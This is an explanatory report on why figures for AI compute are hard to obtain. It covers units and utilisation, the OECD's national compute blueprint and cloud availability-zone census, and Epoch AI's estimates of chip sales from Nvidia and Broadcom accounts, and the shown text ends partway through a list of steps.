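# Data gaps in measuring AI compute: why supply, demand and customer figures are hard to obtain and how to improve them

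## What AI compute is and which figures are missing

AI compute is the specialised hardware, with its software, on which developers train and run artificial intelligence systems. The term can also mean the amount of calculation this equipment can do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a similar definition in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). This definition covers even a student's laptop, but the most important figures concern data centres, large buildings full of AI chips. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip (*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, The Decoder, 2026). Epoch AI had to estimate that total from financial reports and analysts' figures. Nobody publishes a complete,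 checked account of how many AI chips exist, where they are, who uses them and for what.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, and most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Much of their speed comes from circuits that only multiply matrices. In each processing block of Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle, compared with 256 for the general-purpose circuits, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

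Developers use these chips mainly for training and inference. In training, the system builds a model by going through its data many times and adjusting its internal numbers until its output is good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A training run takes far more calculation than a single answer. But a company trains a model only a few times and then answers requests all day, so inference usually takes more calculation over a model's life, as the OECD points out. The same chips can often do either job, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one they are doing.

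### From chip designer to end user

A chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and each company has a different part of the data needed to count the chips. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, describe most of this supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

| Link in the chain | Examples | Figures it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (with Google) | Chips sold of each model, the price, the direct buyer |
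| Manufacturer | TSMC, Samsung | Chips produced for each designer |
| Server maker | Supermicro, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Servers built and where it shipped them |
| Data-centre owner | Often the cloud provider; sometimes a property company or joint venture | Machines installed, electricity drawn |
| Cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Each customer's hours of use and bill |
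| AI developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Chips it uses, and the split between training and inference |
| End user | A business or a private subscriber | Its own requests and spending |

Chips become harder to trace as soon as they reach server makers. Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, to whom it ships, from indirect customers further down the chain, and a direct customer may be a firm that only assembles servers. Nvidia therefore had to estimate where much of its product was going. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual accounts for fiscal 2026, it estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

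Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, know much more because they must record who used which machines, and for how long, to bill their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these records. The providers publish much less than they record, since they treat the details as commercially sensitive. Carpinelli and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 65% of the world cloud market, give no formal breakdown of revenue between AI and ordinary services such as web hosting. Google and Meta also do not disclose the revenues and profits of their AI laboratories. A business that pays a developer per million tokens (short pieces of text) cannot tell how many chips produced them.

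### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures computing work, and the number per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, so work equals speed multiplied by time. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes count that step as two FLOP, to match the way chip makers usually report performance.

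A chip's speed depends on number precision, meaning how many binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares high and low precision to writing the same sum of money as "$15,228,349,053.84" and as "$15 billion". Shorter numbers take less memory and less work to process. Developers trained mainly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, switched to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second (roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) at 16 bits, and twice that at 8 bits.

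Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 give larger numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8. These assume "sparsity", which means the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Without it the values halve, as the University of Tübingen notes in the guide to its own H100s. An analyst who copies the largest figure will therefore report four times the speed of one who uses the ordinary ("dense") 16-bit figure for the same chip.

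Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database adds up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the ratio uses only chip specifications, two clusters with the same total can perform quite differently if one has a poor network between its chips. The choice of unit also affects how fast the world's stock of AI compute appears to grow.

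A chip-hour (GPU-hour, for GPUs) is one chip reserved for one hour. Cloud providers commonly bill by the chip-hour, and the customer pays whether or not the chip is busy. An H100 can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour, according to the arithmetic in *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting.

Electricity companies think in megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the other processors, switches and storage around it need about as much again, and then there is the cooling. Pilz and colleagues estimate the peak demand of a site as follows:

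power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × overhead of the building

The factor 2.03 covers the rest of the computing equipment, and the product up to that point is the IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers. A further factor, 1.10 in 2025, covers the building's overhead. When a company announces a data centre's capacity in megawatts, the figure may refer to the IT power or the whole site, and there is no standard. Either figure is an upper limit, since average consumption is usually only a fraction of the peak.

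Utilisation is harder to define because the term covers two different measures. One is the share of available hours for which somebody has reserved the chip. The other is the share of peak speed that the chip delivers while it runs. The two can differ widely. In a university cluster of 319 GPUs, half the jobs kept less than 5% of the chip's processing units busy on average, according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). A job in this kind of cluster typically has exclusive use of its chips until its reservation ends, so a chip counts as reserved however little it does.

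For training, engineers usually measure the share of peak speed by model FLOP utilisation, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines as

(tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s.

This ratio falls when a chip waits for data from memory, but the usual monitoring screen can still show the chip as fully occupied. Values well under 50% are normal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a training figure of 21% of peak in steady state, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

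Nvidia's engineers had trouble measuring utilisation even in their own company. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large internal clusters and found average training utilisation of about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% they considered healthy. They had no such measurement for 80% of the chip-hours. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54%, but counters inside the chips showed less than 26%. The software's formula had miscounted the operations of a newer type of model. Even if the law requires a company to report its utilisation, the company cannot report a measurement it has never made.

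Consider, then, a cluster of 100,000 H100s described in each of these units.

| Unit | The cluster |
|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits | about 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Chip-hours available per day | 2.4 million |
| Peak power of the chips alone | 70 MW |
| Peak IT power | about 142 MW |
| Peak power of the whole site | about 156 MW |
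| Work per day at 40% of 16-bit peak | about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Work per day at 20% of 16-bit peak | about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The daily work is the peak speed multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day and by the utilisation. The last two rows have the same number of chips and the same rated speed, but their output differs by half. A cluster of this size was rather less than 1% of Epoch AI's total for the world's stock in January 2026.

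### Supply, demand and customers

Supply figures measure how much compute companies have made, installed or offered for rent, and where. Demand figures measure how much is in use, plus how much more customers would use at the current price if they could get it. Customer-level figures measure how much each customer buys or rents, and from whom. Suppose the owner of the cluster above has rented out all 100,000 chips, and potential customers want another 30,000 at the same price. Supply is 100,000 chips and demand is 130,000. If one customer rents 60,000 of the chips and two others share the rest, only customer-level figures would include that.

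Supply is the easiest of these to observe because chips and buildings are physical things that somebody has to sell, ship and connect to the grid. Even so, when Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for AI supercomputers, they estimated that they had captured only 10–20% of existing capacity. The total also depends on when chips are counted. Epoch AI tries to count them on delivery, which may be weeks or months before they start operating, according to its *AI Chip Owners* documentation.

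When every chip is taken, usage equals supply, and usage records omit the demand from customers the provider turned away. Prices could help reveal this unmet demand, since scarcity should push them up, and the large cloud providers post hourly rates. But big customers negotiate their own contracts, often with a minimum annual spend and reserved capacity, and the terms are often private. Those contracts also contain customer-level figures, so outsiders must usually wait for one of the parties to disclose them.

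### Where a chip stands, who owns it and who uses it

A country's AI compute can be counted by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Norway with 10,000 AI chips and rents all of it to a French firm, which trains its models there. The chips are Norwegian by location, since they use Norwegian electricity and come under Norwegian law, but American by ownership and French by use. All three answers are correct. A world table that applies one rule throughout will count the chips once, but if each government picks the rule that gives it the highest figure, the same 10,000 chips will be counted as 30,000.

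Cases like this are common. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders", because a customer can send data to a distant machine and get the result back over the network. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. The operator need not be the owner, so the Norwegian example could involve a fourth nationality. The operator's nationality also has legal consequences, since a government may claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad. These shares are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify the operator of 53% of the projects.

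Some companies also use AI compute that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI owns very little hardware, yet it was using about 10–15% of the compute in operation at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. SpaceX trains its own models but also rents out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

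Different users need different figures. A ministry drafting a national AI strategy needs to know what compute its researchers and firms can use, at home or abroad, and the OECD concluded in 2023 that no country had sufficient data for this. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) have compared countries' compute to judge their standing in AI. Grid planners need to know location and megawatts, and care little about who rents the machines. A competition authority needs customer-level figures to see whether a few providers decide who gets compute. Export control officials must trace chips to their final owner, and now also ask who is renting them remotely. Forecasters of AI progress want to know how much compute each leading developer has and how much of it goes into research and training, but hardly any developers publish how they allocate it.

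## The OECD's attempt to measure national compute

After two years of work on how to measure AI compute, the OECD concluded that no country had sufficient data. The work began in January 2021 with a task force on the data centres, cloud capacity, software and staff available to governments, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021). An expert group began meeting that April to address the broader questions of how much AI compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. Five years later, the OECD can answer a much narrower question: which AI chips a customer can rent from certain cloud providers in each country.

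### The blueprint of 2023

The expert group had close ties to the industry it wanted to measure. Its three chairs came from Nvidia, Anthropic and the British government, and staff of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Intel and IBM contributed to the OECD's blueprint. Some of these companies hold the missing figures, and Nvidia stood to gain if governments decided that they had too little compute. In its first year the group held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey to settle what AI compute is and how to measure it.

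The OECD group defined AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI work efficiently. A stack is a set of layers that work together, such as processors, memory, storage, the network between machines and the software on top. The group included "specialised" and "efficiently" to separate AI compute from computing in general, since almost any computer can run some AI model slowly. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a supercomputer may train a neural network one day and run a scientific simulation the next, and the definition does not specify how much of that machine to count as AI compute.

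The OECD also reported that nobody had managed to define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute", because the stacks are too complex. Users' needs also differ. A company training a large model wants thousands of chips in one place, while a phone can run a small finished model. Standard speed tests do not help much because each one measures a single task under strict conditions. The TOP500 list, for example, ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve linear equations. Adding up speeds across machines is also misleading. Ten small supercomputers with the combined speed of one large one cannot do the large one's job, since a program cannot normally run across all ten. The blueprint instead suggests grouping systems by performance and counting how many a country has in each group.

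Measuring national compute doesn't require a perfect unit. Epoch AI produces a usable total in H100-equivalents, even though they ignore memory and networks. But governments lack a list of the AI chips on their territory, by model and cluster, from which they could calculate peak speed, power or H100-equivalents as needed.

The group looked for substitutes in thirteen existing sources, including Stanford University's *AI Index*, the TOP500 and an internet traffic forecast by the network equipment maker Cisco, but none measures a country's AI compute. The group then drew up its own list of indicators "under discussion". The table shows the main ones and who would have to supply the numbers.

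| Proposed indicator | Kind of figure | Who has the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the country, their processors and their owners | Supply | Data-centre owners, cloud providers |
| Share of clusters' capacity in use for AI | Demand | Cluster operators |
| Number of cluster users, public and private | Customer-level | Cluster operators |
| Cloud providers' share of AI compute, compared with academic centres | Supply | Cloud providers, universities |
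| Price of renting AI compute, per hour or per FLOP | Price | Cloud providers, who post list prices |
| Compute needed for training and inference, by application | Demand | AI developers |
| Spending on computing by ministries and by firms of different sizes | Demand | Ministries, firms |
| Students in relevant degrees, skills in job databases | Skills | Universities, job sites |
| Mentions of AI compute in national AI plans | Policy | Anyone with the documents |

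A civil servant could fill in the last row within a week, but it gives no information about how much compute a country has. The first four rows would, but the OECD found that much of the data for them might be neither public nor available as national totals, and that companies might regard their cloud capacity and number of hardware customers as commercially sensitive. It recommended that companies, governments, universities and national statistical offices work together to collect the data. The blueprint also did not settle whether compute counts as "domestic" based on its location or its owner.

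### What the survey can show

In March and April 2022 the group surveyed people with some knowledge of AI compute. The OECD received 118 responses, some of them incomplete, with 37% from private companies, 30% from academia and 20% from government. The group asked whether respondents' organisations measured how much AI compute they had. Of the 78 people who answered, 27% said yes, 22% said they used some metrics but not regularly, 31% said no, and 20% did not know.

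These percentages do not describe organisations in general, because the group aimed the survey at experts and did not draw a random sample. Nearly two thirds of the respondents worked in organisations with more than 250 people, about six were in Asia, and two or three were in Africa. Even with a random sample of 78, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points in each direction. A third of the respondents also left this question blank. If none of them measured their compute, the share among all 118 respondents would be 18%.

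Some 40 survey respondents, though interested enough in AI compute to answer a questionnaire about it, either had no way of measuring their organisation's compute or did not know whether the organisation had a way to measure it. As with utilisation in Nvidia's own clusters, a government that asks companies for such figures should expect many blanks, even from those willing to answer. The published results contain no amounts of compute, so they could not have been used to calculate a national total.

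In the survey, 52% of 77 respondents reported difficulty getting enough AI compute, but this figure is a poor measure of unmet demand. Among those who answered a question about the main barriers, 44% named cost and only 13% named availability, which suggests that the difficulty in early 2022 was mostly about cost. An organisation that finds compute too expensive does not add to demand at the current price. The responses were collected before the release of ChatGPT, so they provide little information about demand since then.

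### The unnamed cloud provider

The blueprint contains one set of demand figures from inside a company, a large cloud provider that did not want to be named for reasons of commercial confidentiality. The provider told the OECD that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, with 3–4.5% going to training and 4–4.5% to inference. About 60% of the AI spending was on machines with accelerators and 40% on machines with ordinary processors.

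The figures were valuable because few estimates at the time separated AI from other computing, and even fewer separated training from inference. They also showed that two fifths of this provider's AI revenue came from machines without an AI chip, which a count of accelerators would have missed. That share has probably fallen since, because the large language models behind today's chatbots depend heavily on accelerators.

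Outsiders can do little to check the figures, however, because the provider is unnamed. The two parts add up to 7–9%, not the stated total of 7–10%, and readers cannot ask the provider about the difference. They also cannot tell how large the provider was, which countries its customers were in, or whether its definition of AI spending resembled anyone else's, and researchers cannot repeat the measurement a year later. Since the provider gave shares of spending without the total, nobody can convert them into an amount of compute. Google, by contrast, published a comparable figure under its own name, reporting that machine learning took less than 15% of its energy use in each year from 2019 to 2021. Readers can at least compare that with the company's other statements about energy.

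### Counting cloud regions

Cloud providers can keep the number of their chips secret, but to sell computing they have to tell customers which machines they can rent and where. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used this information for what they describe as the first attempt to map the world's public cloud GPUs, meaning those that any paying customer can rent. They were interested in location because a government can most easily enforce its rules on buildings in its territory. For instance, it could require an audit before a developer trains a model there.

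They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose six providers that together have most of the world market: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.
2. In October 2023 they went through the providers' websites and customer pages and listed every cloud region. A region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and it usually has the name of a nearby city.
3. They matched the names to a database of world cities, which gave them an approximate location and a country for each region.
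4. For every region they noted which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent. These were the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100, which was then the most powerful, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits.
5. For each country they counted all the regions, the regions with at least one of the five chips, and the regions with each chip.
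6. They sorted the countries by their best chip. They took the A100 and H100 as suitable for training advanced models, and the V100 as more suitable for inference.

They also interviewed ten experts, three of whom worked for large cloud providers, to check the method and help explain the results.

The census found 187 regions in 39 economies, and 101 of those regions offered at least one of the chips. The table shows a selection.

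| Country | All regions | With any of the chips | With V100 | With A100 | With H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 81 | 48 | 9 |

China and the United States together had almost half of the cloud regions with chips. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues called the 17 economies with A100s or H100s the "Compute North" and the 13 with only V100s the "Compute South". They called the rest of the world, including nine countries whose cloud regions had none of these chips, the "Compute Desert".

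The study became the pilot for an OECD working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). The OECD's summary, *The geography of AI compute*, lists 13 member countries with training-grade chips and another four with chips for inference only. It also counts 101 regions in OECD countries, with or without chips. According to the pilot's country table, only 52 of these had chips. The world total of regions with chips is also 101, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

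Export controls explain part of the pattern. The United States had banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China, and soon extended the ban to the A800 and H800. The researchers found no H100s in Chinese public clouds, and no A800s or H800s for rent anywhere. These findings are limited evidence about the controls because they cover only public clouds. One of the experts thought any smuggled chips would go to private clusters, since a public cloud provider that openly offered them would risk its other business with Nvidia.

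Brazil and Switzerland had only older chips, and export controls do not explain why. The experts suggested that distance matters much less for training than for inference. A developer in São Paulo can usually send a training job to Virginia and wait for the result, so providers concentrate their best chips in a few places, mostly in the United States, where the first large customers were. Users of a voice assistant notice a delay if the server is too far away, so providers have a reason to spread chips for inference around the world. If this is right, a country in the "Compute South" may have good access to training compute without having any within its borders. The census measures where a government has jurisdiction over rentable chips, not what compute its researchers and companies can use.

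### From regions to availability zones

The working paper extended the method to nine providers that together account for more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud. The OECD has since automated the count and made it more detailed. Its software now queries each provider's API, an interface that lets programs request information from each other, and retrieves the list of machines for rent in every availability zone, a subdivision of a region that contains one or more data centres. According to the OECD's notes on the method, anyone with an ordinary customer account can make the same queries.

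The automated version also covers many more chips. The pilot covered only Nvidia chips, which left out Google's TPUs, among others. The new list has around forty chip models, which the OECD sorts into four tiers using technical documentation and expert advice. In the table below, fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further for a particular purpose.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
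| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100, B300, A40 and L40S; Google TPU v7; Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P4 and M60 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones without any of these chips in a fifth category. It then calculates the share of each country's zones in each tier. It also counts the zones that offer each chip model.

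### How far to trust the count

The main weakness of the count is that it records whether a type of chip is available to rent in a zone, but not how many there are. Suppose one country has three zones with a few H100s each, and another has a single zone with the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier. All four zones are in Tier 1, so the first country's count is three times the second's, although it may have less than a thousandth of the compute.

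The OECD's percentages can also mislead because they ignore how many zones a country has and how many chips each zone offers. A country whose only zone offers a handful of H100s has 100% of its zones in Tier 1, while a country with 50 zones, 30 of which offer H100s by the thousand, has 60%. The second country's share would fall further if a provider opened a new zone there without AI chips, even though the country had lost no compute.

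The number of regions and zones also depends on how each provider divides its network. If a provider splits one region into two, the country's count rises even if no chips are added. This may affect the comparison of China and the United States. The pilot found 27 regions with chips in China and 22 in the United States, but the experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The researchers concluded that data on quantities would probably strengthen the pattern they had found, with the United States further ahead. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of ten people whom the researchers found through professional contacts. None of the ten, including the three who worked for cloud providers, would or could give a number.

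The census also leaves out compute that is not for public rent. The pilot counted one cloud region and no chips in Finland, which put the country in the "Compute Desert". Yet Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs, in the town of Kajaani. The census excluded LUMI because it is a government facility, and it would not have counted LUMI's chips anyway because Nvidia did not make them. Private clusters are a larger omission. Chips that a company buys for its own use do not appear in a provider's rental catalogue. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced an investment in 340,000 Nvidia H100s and A100s.

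Tier 1 is so broad that it includes both the A40, which Nvidia sells for graphics as well as AI, and the B300, which is many times faster. Its boundary also doesn't move with the technology, so the A100, which was three years old at the time of the pilot, still counts as a top-tier chip in 2026. As providers install old A100s in more places, the number of Tier 1 zones will rise, even in countries that are falling behind in the chips developers now use for their largest models.

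The chip list also appears to contain a mistake. In April 2026 the OECD's page listed Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and a lower tier. A zone whose best chip is a TPU v3 could therefore count as suitable for training or not, depending on which entry the software used. The effect on the totals is probably small, since the double listing doesn't affect zones that have another Tier 1 chip.

Comparing the pilot with the automated version would not show a trend, because the method and coverage have changed. The researchers counted regions in 2023, while the software counts zones. The V100 was classified as a chip for inference and is now classified as also capable of fine-tuning. The automated version covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the smaller Exoscale, but not yet Oracle, CoreWeave or Huawei. Huawei was in the pilot, so its absence could lower China's count even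 if nothing about the chips in China has changed. The OECD advises caution in comparing different versions of the data.

The researchers know most of these limits and state the main one. In the OECD's summary, they defend the method as reliable, transparent and cheap compared with the alternatives, and say that the data are available. Because the OECD publishes its full list, outsiders can check it and find the double entry for the TPU v3, but they have to take the unnamed cloud provider's spending shares on trust. The OECD can also update the count regularly, because repeating it costs little and doesn't require any company's cooperation.

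The method also works well for yes-or-no questions. If no provider in the sample offers an A100 or better chip in a country, a hospital there that is barred from sending its data abroad cannot rent one from those providers. A government can act on that without knowing how many chips there are elsewhere. This makes the categories more trustworthy than the counts, and "none" is the most trustworthy category, within the limits of the providers and chips covered. A "yes" could mean three chips or 100,000, so the OECD plans to add estimates of energy consumption and data-centre capacity to indicate scale.

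### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD also intended to use the count in a ranking of countries' AI policies and capabilities. According to the abstract of the 2025 working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, the work would contribute data to a forthcoming index. The OECD (2026) published the technical paper for this index, *The OECD.AI Index*, in February 2026. The index measures how far member countries have carried out the organisation's recommendations on AI, and combines existing indicators from the OECD's AI website with new ones.

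The Index has 28 indicators in five policy areas, according to the OECD's foreword. Compute fits most naturally in the "AI-enabling ecosystem" area, since the OECD's 2019 AI principles treat it as part of the infrastructure that governments should foster. To combine measures of compute, skills and research, the OECD estimates missing values, converts every indicator to a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up.

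This makes the limits of the zone count harder to see. A reader of the original data knows that a figure of 60% refers to zones, but once the OECD converts it to a score and combines it with others, the reader sees only that one country is ahead of another. If the zone shares go into the Index unchanged, a country whose only zone is a small Tier 1 zone will get the maximum on that measure, and a country with several enormous clusters and many ordinary zones will get less. The OECD warns in its summary against reading the results as a definitive measure of success, because a country may sensibly decide to rent compute abroad or build a public supercomputer instead. There is no obvious way to allow for that choice in a composite score. The Index also covers only OECD members, so it can't be used to compare them with China, which had more cloud regions with AI chips than any other country in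 the pilot.

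## Estimating chip sales from company accounts

Company accounts can be used to estimate how many AI chips there are, which the OECD's count cannot show. Most large chip makers must publish their revenue every quarter, so an analyst who knows a company's revenue from a chip and the chip's approximate price can divide the first by the second to estimate the number sold. The AI Chip Sales database, which Epoch AI launched in January 2026, uses this method where it can. It now covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The estimates are worldwide totals for all buyers, and their quality depends on how much each company discloses.

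### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue each quarter, split into networking and compute, which is mostly chips and servers. Epoch AI starts its estimate of chip sales from the compute revenue.

| Nvidia's fiscal period | Data-centre revenue | Of which compute |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion (estimate) |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
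| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| Feb – Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The compute figure includes some software and cloud services, about $2 billion in 2024, so the researchers treat 95–99% of it as hardware.

They then have to split the revenue between chip models, which Nvidia does not do consistently in its accounts. Its executives give partial figures to investors. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's. For the next quarter, it said Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue. Epoch AI used such remarks to estimate each chip's share of revenue in each quarter. Nvidia never separated the H100 from the H200, a version with more memory, so the database combines them as Hopper, the name of their generation. The researchers had little information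 about the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, and set its sales to zero.

The last step is to divide revenue by price. Nvidia no longer publishes prices for its main AI chips, so the researchers used press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip.

| Chip | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
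| H20 (a slower Hopper chip for China), 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 |

Analysts disagree about these prices, partly because they mean different things by the price of a chip. Most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the price of a B200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price pays for network equipment, which Nvidia counts as networking revenue, and part goes to other companies if they assemble the rack. Epoch AI started from $35,000–40,000 per chip and widened the range at both ends, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

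Nvidia, for example, sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the spring of 2025, before the American government stopped the exports. Dividing that revenue by a price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip gives between 354,000 and 460,000 chips, or about 400,000 at the mid-range price of $11,400. The uncertainty comes entirely from the price, because the revenue is known. For most other chips, the revenue is also an estimate.

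### What Nvidia's own totals confirm

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion up to October, excluding China. That works out at $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue, which also leaves out the versions made for China, was higher, at about $126 billion. The number of chips then depends heavily on the price:

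$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

The lower price gives 5 million, too far from Huang's count of 4 million to be explained by rounding, so the higher price fits better. The full model uses a different price range for each year and gives 4.3 million, about 8% more than Huang's count.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers raised their assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so their result is not an independent prediction of it. Their revenue estimate is also 26% higher than Huang's and their average price 17% higher, but these differences mostly cancel out when revenue is divided by price. Rounding and server parts may each account for some of the extra revenue. The L40 probably explains little, since one analyst forecast sales of only $2–3 billion for 2023. Huang's figures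 therefore support the estimated number of Hopper chips to within about 10%, but don't settle what customers paid.

The model did worse for Blackwell. Huang's slide gave a total of 6 million GPUs, but according to a note in small type, he was counting each Blackwell chip as two because it contains two pieces of silicon. Nvidia had shipped 3 million by the usual definition. The model's estimate was 2.54 million, which is 15% too low. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because that estimate is equivalent to 5.1 million pieces of silicon, which would not round to 6 million. The disclosed figure was also just above the model's uncertainty range. In the version of the table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, the upper limits for quarterly Blackwell sales add up to only 2.97 million.

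Lower prices could explain the gap. At the average prices in that table, the model's 2.54 million Blackwell chips were worth about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. The same revenue would equal 3 million chips at $33,000 each, the bottom of the assumed range for the cheaper version. Alternatively, the researchers may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. If $18 billion of that revenue came from Blackwell, the estimates would be 3 million Blackwell chips at $39,000 each and 4 million Hopper chips at $27,000 each, which would match both of Huang's counts. But Nvidia's remarks about the revenue split in 2025 were fairly specific, so an error of that size is less likely. Epoch AI left the difference unresolved.

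Across both generations, the model's total of 6.8 million chips is 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. In computing power the gap is about 7%, because the chips missing from the model's total are all Blackwells, each counted as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. Huang's totals can't be used to check when the chips were sold, how many were B300s, or how many went to China. The China figure can only be compared with other analysts' estimates, which Reuters reported as about 1 million H20s shipped in 2024, close to the 960,000 in Epoch AI's table. The analysts probably used much the same revenue figures and price reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a count from the company would be.

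### Companies that disclose less

Google does not publish the number of TPUs it makes or what they cost. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and orders the manufacturing from TSMC in Taiwan, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's accounts:

1. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives told investors that custom processors such as the TPU made up 65–70% of such revenue, or $8–8.5 billion, and network chips the rest.
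2. Meta, the other main customer for custom processors, spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. The figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting it leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google.
3. The researchers estimate what each type of TPU costs to make from the price of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts.
4. They add Broadcom's profit. If the gross margin is 60%, the price is the cost divided by 0.4.
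5. They estimate the share of each TPU type in production, then divide the spending by the average price.

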